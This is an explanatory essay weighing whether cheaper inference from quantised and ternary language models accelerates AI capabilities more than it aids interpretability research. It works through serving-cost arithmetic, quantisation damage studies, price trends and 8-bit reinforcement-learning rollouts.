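# Does cheaper inference from quantised models speed up AI capabilities more than it helps safety research?

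## The objection and the steps needed to judge it

Quantisation means storing the numbers inside a neural network in fewer bits than its developers used when they trained it. A quantised model takes up less memory and costs less to run, usually with some loss of accuracy. Companies quantise language models to save money. A few people who work on AI safety have also been interested in quantisation because a network built from very simple numbers might be easier to understand. But a method that makes a model cheaper for the people studying it also makes it cheaper for everyone else, including those whose only aim is to build more powerful AI.

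A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing through it. Training sets these weights, mostly by making the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and correcting the weights after each attempt. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or sequences of actions, a procedure scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, as when a chatbot answers a question. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of the same work, because the model has to write its answers before they can be scored. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can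 download and run it.

Interpretability is research into what goes on inside a network. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer a model's computations completely. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* lists better oversight and early warning signs among the reasons for wanting this. "AI timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach some high level of capability, often the level at which it could do most human work or cause a catastrophe. Shortening timelines means bringing that date closer, which leaves less time to prepare.

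### A language model made of logic gates

On 17 September 2022, a LessWrong forum member who writes as Am8ryllis published *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability*. It begins by criticising the transformer, the architecture behind the leading language models of the time. A transformer has no well-defined state between one token and the next, which makes it awkward to follow how it processes text. Its weights are continuous numbers that sometimes behave a bit like true-or-false logic, but researchers can't safely treat them that way. Its matrices are also dense, so every output depends at least slightly on every input and researchers can't easily tell which connections matter.

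Am8ryllis proposed returning to the recurrent neural network (RNN), an older design that takes in tokens one at a time and carries a state forward, so that someone can feed it a token and see what changed. The next step is to round every weight to -1, 0 or 1, with as many as possible set to 0, since a connection with zero weight can be deleted. The activations, the signals that pass between units, can take only two values.

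At that point adder trees can replace addition, and comparators can replace the smooth curve that an RNN normally applies to its signals. The whole model becomes a finite-state machine built from logic gates. Engineers already have software for simplifying such circuits, and Am8ryllis suspected that a sparse enough network, once simplified, would separate into mostly independent modules that people could study one by one. SAT solvers, programs that work out whether any set of inputs can make a logical formula true, might help people study them. These solvers may not cope with millions of connections, so Am8ryllis also suggests drawing the circuit with graph-layout software and picking out interesting regions by eye. Am8ryllis admits in a footnote that the hope about modules rests only on a vague intuition that a network has to throw information away to generalise.

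The post then lists four objections to its own plan. Ternary RNNs might never match transformers. A huge mess of gates might be no easier to understand than a mess of decimals. Interpretability of language models might not help with alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). And ternary models might make inference so cheap that they speed up capabilities more than they improve interpretability, leaving the world worse off.

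In answer to this last objection, Am8ryllis suggested that as long as training gets no cheaper, cheaper inference is "probably not a large accelerant to AI timelines?" but added, "I am not at all sure about this."

The post specifically invited disagreement on this point but received little. One commenter rejected almost everything in it except the fondness for RNNs, arguing that a more heavily quantised network would need many more neurons to compete and would be no easier to interpret. Am8ryllis asked whether the commenter also disagreed about the harm a successful model would do, but the replies continued to discuss neurons and never addressed the question. The project continued, and Am8ryllis later described a fairly small language model in *All of Am8ryllis's Comments + Replies*. The model was already in logic-gate form and processed text byte by byte, but the tools for simplifying and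 analysing it were still under construction.

### What the reply takes for granted

The reply assumes that quantisation does not make training cheaper, and there were decent grounds for thinking so. Am8ryllis explained in the comments that three-valued weights do not suit gradient descent, the standard training method, which improves a model by adjusting each weight in tiny amounts. The usual practice was therefore to train with ordinary high-precision numbers and quantise afterwards or gradually during training. With that method, training still costs the full amount, and only running the model becomes cheaper.

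But developers also run models in order to train them, for example in reinforcement learning or when one model writes practice material for another. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes inference computing that companies use to serve users from inference computing that they use during training. It calls the consequences of the second kind less clear, but lists shorter timelines as a possibility. So someone has to check the condition "assuming that it does not make training cheaper" against everything a developer does to produce a finished model.

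The reply's other assumption is that the price of running models matters little to timelines. This no longer looks right, because training alone does not fix a model's abilities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have improved capabilities by letting models use more computing power to write out intermediate steps before they answer, with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Where a model does better by writing more tokens, cheaper tokens allow better performance for the same money. *‘NN sparsity’ directory*, an annotated bibliography on gwern.net, treats compact networks as a case of capability growth in themselves, because once any network reaches a given level of performance, a far more efficient one is likely to follow.

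None of this establishes how large the effect is. A saving from quantised inference could affect every stage of training and still bring AI capabilities forward by only a week.

Even if both assumptions hold, the reply is incomplete, because the objection compares the speed-up in capabilities with the gain in interpretability and the reply addresses only the speed-up. A small speed-up would still outweigh the interpretability gain if that gain were smaller or very unlikely to arrive. Am8ryllis thought it unlikely, and another footnote gives a low probability both to producing a quantised language model of the required kind and to interpreting it afterwards. The order of the steps makes this worse, because the saving could arrive without the understanding. A competitive ternary model would be cheap to run as soon as it existed, but understanding it would also require the circuit to simplify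 into parts that a person can follow.

A ternary RNN that never catches up with transformers would do little harm, because few people would run it. The worry applies only if the proposal at least partly succeeds.

### Three questions that people run together

Disputes of this kind tend to make little progress because the participants are answering different questions. One person asks whether the work helps safety at all, another whether it helps safety more than it helps capabilities, and a third whether it matters that this particular person does it. Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others.

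Whether an efficiency gain helps safety at all depends on what people do with it as well as on the technique. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* describes research as a game on a branching tree of technologies. Some branches end in a safe form of superintelligent AI and others in a dangerous one, and the aim is for humanity to reach a safe one first. The value of a piece of research in this game depends on what it unlocks and on what the other players are trying to do. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* similarly argues that the effect of an idea, even a technical advance in safety, depends on who receives it and what they choose to do with it. For the ternary proposal to help safety, someone would have to understand a model well enough to learn something that matters, and someone in a position to act on that finding would have to do so.

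The first of these is a long way off, even if ternary weights would help. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies tiny networks, some of them RNNs, as test cases for complete understanding. According to ARC's *algzoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters*, the largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. A trillion-parameter model is about thirty billion times that size. Partial understanding may be enough to catch some kinds of bad behaviour, though, so it would be unfair to hold the proposal to ARC's standard.

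Even if low-bit networks do help safety research, the objection denies that they help it more than they help capabilities. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* warns against reducing this question to a yes or a no, since most practical alignment techniques both shorten timelines somewhat and raise the chance of success somewhat. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an alignment technique that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. The complaint against RLHF is that it helps a lot with the alignment a company needs to sell a product, but too little with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence from killing everyone to justify the acceleration. By the same standard, showing that low-bit networks are a little more legible would not be enough to defend the ternary proposal. The added legibility would have to be of a useful kind, and there would have to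 be enough of it to justify the acceleration.

The harm from acceleration is harder to measure than the word "ratio" suggests. The essay *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, which deals with a related plan to improve the particular AI skills that safety research needs, measures the harm in lost time. A shorter timeline leaves less time to campaign for a pause, raise money for a promising technique and develop ways to verify how others use their computing. The essay also expresses doubt that anyone can speed up the safety side alone, because many of the weaknesses that make AI systems bad at alignment research also make them bad at ordinary AI research. Cheaper inference seems an even clearer case of a shared input, because nothing restricts it to safety work.

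The remaining question is whether one person's work changes anything. Many people want efficient networks for reasons unrelated to safety. *Hadamrnn*, for instance, presents a method for training RNNs with binary and sparse ternary weights, with the stated aim of fitting them onto devices with little computing power. If others will produce efficient ternary networks anyway, a safety researcher who abstains from this work gives up the benefit without preventing any harm.

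*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* counters this reassurance with rough arithmetic. People working on AI may outnumber those working on alignment by a thousand to one, but the relevant group is those working on the same sub-problem. ICML 2022, a major machine-learning conference, had about 50 papers on robustness (keeping models reliable under unusual inputs), so one good paper is about a fiftieth of that year's output there. If only work that bears on superintelligent AI is counted, the effective size of the group falls to about ten. That figure is presented as a guess, and it applies to robustness. Quantisation has a much more direct commercial pay-off, so the group working on it is presumably larger.

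People also use this argument selectively. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* points out that it is hard to hold three beliefs together: that a line of safety-relevant work is very tractable, that it overlaps with capabilities, and that capabilities researchers have already made all the easy gains. A similar tension appears in the research group EleutherAI's defence of releasing its language models, given in the comments under Hobbhahn and Räuker's *How harmful are improvements in AI?* The group believed that its contribution to capabilities was very small, partly because its models were far behind the frontier, and that there was a significant chance that useful alignment research needs access to large models. Both claims may be true, but the reply to EleutherAI was that non-aligned researchers can benefit from access if aligned ones can.

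The ternary proposal does better on this test than one might expect. Many people work on low-bit weights, which make inference cheaper. Far fewer seem to be trying to turn a language model into logic gates and interpret the result, which is the work that would improve understanding. One more person might therefore add little to the harm and a good deal to the benefit, but only if they put their effort into interpretation. Someone who spent three years making ternary models competitive and then ran out of money before interpreting them would only have added to the work many others are doing on low-bit weights.

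### The steps, and a model to try them on

To judge the objection, or a similar one about some other efficiency gain, one has to:

1. measure how much cheaper the technique makes inference, at equal quality;
2. find out how much of a developer's own computing goes on inference, including inference inside training;
3. estimate how far that saving would move AI timelines;
4. estimate what the same saving would buy for safety researchers;
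5. test whether the simplified networks really are easier to understand, and whether what researchers learn from them holds for the models people use;
6. account for misuse, and for the defences that cheap models also make affordable;
7. weigh the results, allowing for what others would have done anyway.

A model with a trillion weights is enough to try these steps on. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, it fills 2,000 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits, it fills 500. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which estimates how many tokens the world's chips could produce, uses a real model of this size, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, whose 4-bit weights take up 500 gigabytes. A ternary version would need about 200 gigabytes at the theoretical minimum of 1.58 bits per weight. The hardware has to move weights out of memory repeatedly as a model generates text, so a smaller model also saves time.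 A quarter of the storage does not necessarily mean a quarter of the price, because the chips also have to read other data and do a lot of arithmetic.

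## Measure how much cheaper quantisation makes inference

### Rounding a weight

To quantise a group of weights, a developer chooses a step size, called the scale, divides every weight by it, and rounds each result to the nearest whole number. The developer also clips any number too large for the available bits. Four bits can represent sixteen whole numbers, usually -8 to 7. When the model runs, the chip multiplies the stored whole numbers by the scale to recover roughly the original weights.

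Suppose the group has five weights: 0.42, -0.13, 0.07, -0.70 and 0.02. The largest in absolute value is -0.70. Dividing it by a scale of 0.1 gives -7, which is just inside the range, so no weight needs clipping.

| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Rounded | Multiplied back | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| -0.13 | -1.3 | -1 | -0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
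| -0.70 | -7.0 | -7 | -0.70 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

With this scale, rounding can't move a weight by more than 0.05. The whole numbers take up 20 bits, compared with 80 for the original weights, but the developer also has to store the scale. If every 32 weights share a 16-bit scale, that adds half a bit to each weight, so a trillion-parameter model at "4 bits" takes up about 560 gigabytes instead of 500.

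One very large weight can make quantisation less accurate for the whole group. If the fourth weight were -7.0, a scale of 0.1 would put it at -70, which clips to -8 and is restored as -0.8. A scale of 1 would preserve it but round the other four to zero. Trained language models contain a few such outliers. Removing even one of the most important can make a model output gibberish, according to an explainer by the programmer Sam Rose, quoted in Willison (2026). Some schemes therefore leave the outliers unquantised or keep them in a separate table.

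A ternary network stores each weight as -1, 0 or 1. Using the average size of the five weights, 0.268, as the scale turns 0.42 into 1, -0.70 into -1 and the other three into 0. Multiplying by the scale then gives 0.268 and -0.268 for the first two, which loses the large difference in size between the original weights.

Post-training quantisation applies this kind of rounding to a finished model, so anyone who has the weights can do it. The better methods choose the rounded values more carefully than in the table. GPTQ chooses them to keep the rounding error small. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes GPTQ as the most widely adopted method for quantising weights alone. Other methods rescale or rotate the numbers before rounding to reduce the outliers. In quantisation-aware training, the developer rounds the weights during training, so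 that the model learns to work with the rounded values. The training run normally also keeps a high-precision copy of every weight, so that rounding doesn't erase gradient descent's tiny adjustments.

The savings also depend on whether a scheme quantises the activations. A weight-only scheme stores the weights in few bits but converts them back before multiplying, so the chip moves less data but does the same arithmetic. If the activations are also in few bits, a chip with the right circuits can multiply the low-bit numbers directly, which speeds up the arithmetic too.

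There is little evidence on what precision developers use in 2026. Epoch AI assumes 4-bit integer weights and an 8-bit floating-point attention cache in its serving estimates for Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on its index in May 2026. Nvidia's current chips can also do arithmetic in 4 bits. It is a reasonable guess that the closed frontier models run at 4 or 8 bits too, but outsiders know little about their architecture.

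### The time needed to write a thousand tokens

Fewer bits make inference cheaper mainly by cutting the time the chips spend fetching weights from memory, which they must repeat for every new token. Faster fetching matters less when the chips read a prompt, because they process all its tokens together. One pass through the weights then covers thousands of tokens, and the arithmetic takes much longer than the fetching.

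Epoch AI worked out the times for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which can together read 576 terabytes per second. Each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets back 1,000. At 4 bits the weights take up 500 gigabytes, so one reading takes 0.868 milliseconds (ms), and 1,000 readings take 868 ms. The number of users makes no difference to this, because a single reading produces the next token for everybody. Each user's attention cache, however, needs reading separately. It averages about 0.28 gigabytes, which adds roughly 0.5 ms per user over the whole answer. The time the rack needs to write 1,000 tokens for every user is therefore:

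868 ms + 0.5 ms × number of users

At 16 bits, the same weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, and the first term rises to about 3,470 ms. With 100 users, the rack takes about 918 ms at 4 bits and 3,520 ms at 16 bits, so quantisation makes it about 3.8 times faster. The speedup is close to the full factor of four because the attention caches of 100 users are small compared with the weights.

The factor shrinks as more users share the rack. In Epoch AI's model, arithmetic takes about 1.5 ms per user, most of it spent on the prompt. The rack can do this arithmetic for some users while it reads memory for others, so the total time is roughly the longer of the two. At 4 bits, arithmetic takes longer than reading memory above about 870 users. The next table extends the calculation to 16 bits, keeping arithmetic at 1.5 ms per user in both columns to isolate the effect of memory.

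| Users on the rack | 16-bit weights | 4-bit weights | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,520 ms | 918 ms | 3.8 |
| 870 | 3,910 ms | 1,305 ms | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 4,470 ms | 3,000 ms | 1.5 |
| 3,500 | 5,250 ms | 5,250 ms | 1.0 |

So in this idealised version, a provider with enough traffic to fill the rack gains nothing from quantising only the weights, because each read of the weights already serves thousands of users. A provider that also quantises the activations would keep part of the saving, because its chips would do the arithmetic faster.

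With longer prompts, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at fewer users. At 25,000 tokens, the prompt length Epoch AI uses to represent some agents' work, this happens at about 130 users instead of 870. The attention cache also grows with the length of the text, and quantising the weights doesn't shrink it. At 128,000 tokens the cache would be about fifteen times as large, and the caches of 100 users would add around 730 ms to both versions. Counting memory traffic alone, the speed-up would fall from 3.8 times to about 2.6 times. A provider can quantise the cache too, but that is a separate decision with its own risks to quality.

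Speculative decoding eases the same bottleneck by having the chips read the large model's weights less often. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI puts the gain at a factor of 3 while the model is generating text and 1.6 to 2 overall. A provider that already uses speculative decoding reaches the arithmetic limit with fewer users, so its savings and those from quantisation don't simply multiply.

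Real racks fall well short of their specifications. Epoch AI fitted its formula to 111 real runs of Kimi K2.5, a closely related model, and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their stated memory bandwidth and 65% of their stated arithmetic speed, with about 5 ms of extra delay per token. These corrections cut the estimated output of one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. With the same corrections, the times in the 100-user example become roughly 8,100 ms at 4 bits and 16,700 ms at 16 bits. The speed-up is only about 2.1 times, because the 5 ms delay per token doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

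These runs test the formula but not the switch from 16 to 4 bits, so 2.1 is still an untested prediction. A direct test would run one model at both bit widths on the same chips with the same traffic. Until someone publishes that test for a model of this size, a gain of 2 to 4 times at moderate load, and less on a full rack, seems about as precise an estimate as the evidence allows.

Quantisation also reduces the minimum number of chips needed, regardless of traffic. Each chip in the rack has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so the 16-bit model needs at least eleven chips just to hold its weights, and the 4-bit model needs three. This matters little to a company with thousands of racks, but it may determine whether a small group can run the model.

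### What the model loses

A speed-up of 3.8 overstates the gain if the quantised model is worse than the original. According to Willison, Rose tested a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, at several bit widths. Going from 16 bits to 8 caused almost no loss of quality. At 4 bits the model was "closer to 90%" as good as the original, depending on the measure.

The loss depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, quantised more than 1,500 snapshots of language models, taken at different points in training. The main set had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters and had read up to 206 billion tokens. For each snapshot they measured how much worse it predicted text after quantisation, and they fitted a formula in which this damage is proportional to

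D^0.53 / (N^0.23 × P^5.5)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the bit width. Doubling the training data raises the damage by about 44%, while doubling the size of the model lowers it by about 15%. Bit width matters far more than either. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the damage by almost 5, and going from 4 to 2 multiplies it by about 45. Similar trends appeared with two other quantisation methods and in other families of models, including Llama and Qwen.

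Ouyang and colleagues attribute the effect of training length to how the weights change. Early in training, the weights change a lot from one snapshot to the next, and a model that works despite this can also tolerate some rounding. Late in training, the changes are tiny, often beyond the third or fourth decimal place, and the model seems to rely on that precision to keep improving. Rounding then moves its weights well outside the range they had settled into. This explanation is an intuition with some supporting plots, but it fits the measurements.

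For large models, the formula is fairly reassuring about 4-bit quantisation. A model with 70 billion parameters would have to be trained on more than 17 trillion tokens before 4-bit quantisation made it about 20% less likely to predict the correct next token, and one with 405 billion parameters would need nearly 50 trillion. Putting a trillion parameters into the formula gives a threshold of roughly 85 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates to a model about eighty times larger than any in the main set and about four hundred times as much training data. It also treats every parameter as active for every token, whereas a model like Kimi K2.6 uses only some of them for each token. At 2 and 3 bits, the same study predicts severe losses for models trained on 100 trillion tokens, a scale it projected developers would reach in 2025 or 2026.

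An average can hide damage to a particular skill. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier in the text. They switched off heads that help a model pick the right one of two names, until each model had lost the same amount of support from them. The rest of the network made up for the whole loss in a model with 410 million parameters, but about three quarters of the loss reached the output in one with 12 billion. Quantising the heads to 4 bits gave the same pattern.

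This result may be compatible with the finding that larger models suffer less, because the two studies measured different things. Ouyang and colleagues quantised whole models and measured the average result. Gupta and colleagues held the damage fixed and measured how much of it the network repaired. Larger models may well suffer less damage from the same rounding and also repair less of the damage they do suffer. A large quantised model therefore needs testing on the tasks that matter, because neither its average score nor a smaller model's good results will show how well it performs them.

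Quantising a model to 2 bits damages it differently from quantising it to 4 bits. Zhou and colleagues tested how well quantised versions of Llama-3.1-8B and three similar models recalled simple facts. When the 4-bit Llama got a fact wrong, the right answer had usually slipped only a few places in its ranking of possible next words. In the 2-bit version, the right answer fell thousands of places, and the model produced common words such as "the". The researchers then copied internal signals from the 16-bit model into the quantised ones. This often restored the 4-bit model's correct answer, so the later steps of its computation still worked. It did nothing for the 2-bit model, because its later layers could not use a correct signal.

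Ternary weights hold less than 2 bits each, so this applies to the ternary proposal. Rounding a finished 16-bit model with the usual methods is unlikely to produce a useful ternary network. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a collapsed model needs something like retraining. This makes Am8ryllis's assumption that training would get no cheaper seem safer, because getting the largest saving in inference probably means paying for a training run designed around it.

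Training at low precision from the start does much better than rounding to 2 bits, but it may still reduce quality somewhat. Ouyang and colleagues trained two models with BitNet b1.58, a method that produces ternary weights, and compared them with ordinary 16-bit models. Early on, the ternary models matched or slightly beat the 16-bit ones, helped by a higher learning rate. The ternary model with 120 million parameters gradually fell behind, and the one with 1.2 billion later did too. Both are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show whether a trillion-parameter ternary model would lose a little quality or a lot. They do suggest that short training runs will make ternary networks look better than they would after longer training.

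A fair estimate of the saving has to account for lost quality. One way is to estimate how much larger the quantised model would have to be to match the original. If it needed 20% more parameters, the 4-bit rack with 100 users would take about 1,090 ms and the speed-up would fall from 3.8 to 3.2. The 20% is invented for the example, but the adjustment is easy once someone has measured the real figure.

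### The tenfold limit

Going from 16 bits per weight to the ternary minimum of 1.58 shrinks the weights 10.1 times. Hardware can get very close to this by packing five ternary weights into one 8-bit byte. There is little left to gain after that, because weights with only two values would still take one bit each, a further factor of 1.6. Saving more memory on weights would then require having fewer of them or compressing them.

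Am8ryllis's plan includes using fewer weights, which would save memory beyond the tenfold limit. But this is sparsity rather than quantisation, and it needs separate evidence. Ternary weights could also reduce arithmetic on specially designed chips, because multiplying by -1, 0 or 1 only requires subtracting, skipping or adding.

The tenfold figure also doesn't apply to a model that already runs at 4 bits, because ternary weights reduce its memory use by a factor of at most 2.5. The next table gives the gains for the trillion-parameter model with 100 users, first with ideal hardware and then with Epoch AI's corrections for real racks. The table assumes that the ternary model is as good as the others, which nobody has shown at this size.

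| Change in the weights | Reduction in weight memory | Speed-up, ideal rack | Speed-up, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits to 4 bits | 4.0 times | 3.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 16 bits to ternary | 10.1 times | 9.0 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 bits to ternary | 2.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.3 times |

Comparing a new method with a 16-bit baseline is probably the most common way to exaggerate its effect, though that baseline was reasonable in 2022. If developers already serve their models at 4 bits, the last row of the table, not the second, shows how much acceleration the ternary proposal could cause by making inference cheaper. Those developers have already made the saving in the first row, and a safety researcher can't undo it by declining to work on ternary networks.

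### How much of the fall in prices comes from quantisation

People often cite the rapid fall in AI prices as evidence of efficiency gains, but estimates of the rate differ enormously. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. The decline may be slowing. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, in *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, reports from the same study that the cost initially fell 66% a quarter, and 32% a quarter two years later. Even at 32%, the cost would fall by a factor of nearly five a year.

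Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a somewhat slower fall in price, of 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price of a token, because newer models often write many more tokens to reach an answer. To try to separate the causes, they also looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to running costs because hosts compete. At a given level of performance, these prices fell about 4.6 times a year. After allowing for better hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining fall, about 3 times a year, to algorithmic progress.

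This category covers every technical improvement outside the hardware, including better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Quantisation presumably belongs there too, but the study doesn't estimate its share separately. The estimate is also uncertain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it is 3.2, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. That figure applies to models that were a good deal when they were released. Across all the open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted price on that benchmark did not clearly fall.

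*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same 3.2 and explains why some raw estimates are higher, with falls of between 9 and 900 times a year. Those estimates include the effects of hardware and pricing, as well as savings that developers gained through extra training. A small model trained for much longer than usual is cheap to run for its ability. By one estimate the paper cites, each tenfold saving in inference gained this way takes ten to a hundred times more training. According to Ouyang and colleagues, long training also makes a model more fragile under quantisation, so these two ways of saving money partly conflict.

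Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. He related the list prices of hundreds of models to their estimated capability and found that the price per token, at constant capability, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). Models already on sale hardly changed in price. The fall came almost entirely from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, and there was no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu's estimate differs from those of the other studies partly because he looked at the whole market, while they followed the cheapest model at each level of performance.

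A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper. If a new model charges half as much per token but writes three times as many, the task costs 50% more. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts per task came from a single round of measurements in the summer of 2026, and he had to apply them to all the earlier months. The first version of his paper gave a result on this point, which he has since withdrawn. Quantisation on its own makes each token cheaper to produce, so measuring its effect on the cost of a task also requires checking the number of tokens.

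None of these studies measures how much of the fall comes from quantisation, so we can only set rough bounds. Over the nineteen months that Gundlach and colleagues studied, algorithmic progress at 3.2 times a year adds up to a factor of about 6.4. If every provider had moved from 16 bits to 4 in that time and cut costs by the full factor of four, quantisation would account for about three quarters of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale, because the factors multiply). If they had moved only from 8 bits to 4 and halved costs, it would account for a little over a third. Nobody has shown that either happened, and the savings on real racks are smaller. It is clearer that quantisation alone can't sustain a trend of this size. Going from 4 bits to ternary would shrink the weights 2.5 times, and even if costs fell by as much, that would equal less than ten months of progress at 3.2 times a year.

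Prices are also a poor guide to costs. On AIME, a mathematics benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell 11.7 times a year across all models but only 4.7 times among open-weight ones. They take such gaps as a sign that competition was reducing profit margins. A company can also sell below cost to win customers, or quantise its model and keep the saving. Zhu warns that list prices may differ greatly from costs in a market with subsidised and strategic pricing. Costs matter more than prices for judging the objection, because a developer that uses its own model to help train the next one pays for the chips and electricity, whatever it charges its customers.

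## Follow the saving into training and research

Am8ryllis's reply to the objection depended on training staying as expensive as before. That was a fair assumption for most language model training in 2022. When a model learns by predicting the next token of existing text, the chips can process a whole passage at once, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to write the text first.

### One step of reinforcement learning

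At each step, the model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each problem in a batch. The developer's software scores the answers, adjusts the model's weights and copies the new weights to the chips that generate the answers before the next step.

Scoring and adjusting can process all the tokens of an answer together, but writing requires a separate pass through the model for every token, so writing takes a larger share of the time as answers get longer. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by training Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics. As the maximum rollout length was raised from 1,000 tokens to 16,000, rollouts took more than 70% of the training time once the maximum exceeded 8,000. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 80% for another system.

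Mathematical answers are quick to check, so these shares may be higher than is typical. If scoring one answer took an hour of software tests, writing answers would take up a smaller share of the time.

### What faster rollouts do for the whole run

If a technique speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the speed-up of the whole job is:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The unaffected part, 1 − f, takes as long as before, and the affected part shrinks from f to f/s. If rollouts take 70% of the time and become twice as fast, the total falls to 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 of what it was, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Even if rollouts took no time, the run would be only 3.3 times as fast.

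Going from 16 bits to 8 would ideally double the speed, but real systems gain much less. Xi and colleagues measured speed-ups of between 1.07 and 1.33 times on Nvidia H100 chips. Larger models gained more, but spreading a model over more chips reduced the gain because the chips spent more time passing data to each other. Using 8 bits instead of 16 made a model with 32 billion parameters run about 1.3 times as fast on two chips, but only about 1.1 times as fast on four.

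Qiu and colleagues found that quantising the weights and activations made an 8-billion-parameter model generate text 10–20% faster. With answers of up to 20,000 tokens, the attention cache was the bigger bottleneck because it filled the memory, so the software repeatedly had to interrupt answers and waste work already done on them. Storing only the cache in 8 bits made generation 38% faster, and quantising the weights and activations as well raised the gain to 44%.

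The largest of these experiments comes from the online retailer Shopee. *Each Prompt Matters* (Shopee LLM Team, 2025) describes training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on 256 H100 chips, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens. Switching to 8-bit rollouts cut rollout time by 30% and total training time by nearly 20%. By the formula, rollouts therefore took up about two thirds of the original training time. The paper's table of speed-ups suggests a total saving of about 23%, which would put that share at a little over three quarters.

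| Experiment | Model | Rollout speed-up, 16 to 8 bits | Speed-up of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 8 to 32 billion parameters | 1.07 to 1.33 | 1.16 (8 billion only) |
| Qiu and colleagues | 8 billion | 1.1 to 1.2; 1.44 with the cache | not given |
| Qiu and colleagues | 30 billion, mixture of experts | 1.3 to 1.5 | not given |
| Shopee LLM Team | hundreds of billions, mixture of experts | 1.4 | about 1.25 |

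Only part of the 1.16 speedup in the first row came from faster rollouts. Rollouts on that model were about 1.1 times as fast, which alone would speed up the whole run by about 7%. The rest of the gain came from doing the other phases in 8 bits as well, which made them 1.41 times as fast.

These experiments don't cover a trillion-parameter model going from 16 bits to 4. The corrected estimate for a rack with 100 users was a 2.1-times speedup. If rollouts took 70% of the time, that would make the whole run about 1.6 times as fast. But rollouts usually run in much larger batches, where quantised weights save less. The saving should grow towards the end of each batch, when most answers are finished and the chips are reading all the weights to finish a few very long ones.

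A developer can use the saving to have the model write more answers to each problem, rather than to shorten the run. The usual training method compares the scores of these answers, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every answer gets the same score. The Shopee team found that writing more answers per problem reduced the proportion of such problems by 17%. Cheaper rollouts can therefore produce a better model for the same money.

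### When the writer and the learner differ

The saving doesn't help if the model stops learning. Standard training methods work best when the model that writes the answers is identical to the one that learns from them, because each adjustment depends on how likely the model was to write each token. If a developer quantises the model that writes the answers but keeps the one that learns at 16 bits, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

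Some disagreement exists even without quantisation. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to using separate software for generating text and for training, which can give different probabilities from the same weights. Quantisation makes it worse, and *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) deliberately creates a large mismatch with 8-bit rollouts to test a remedy.

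Developers can't easily avoid the problem by quantising more carefully. The better post-training methods need a calibration stage, which can take tens of minutes even for an 8-billion-parameter model, according to Xi and colleagues. The weights change at every step, so repeating the calibration each time would take more time than it saved, and developers are left with quick, cruder rounding.

Small differences in token probabilities compound over a long answer because the probabilities are multiplied together. If the learner gave every token a probability just 0.1% higher than the writer did, it would be about 55 times as likely as the writer to produce a given 4,000-token answer, and about nine million times as likely to produce a given 16,000-token one. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows why length might matter.

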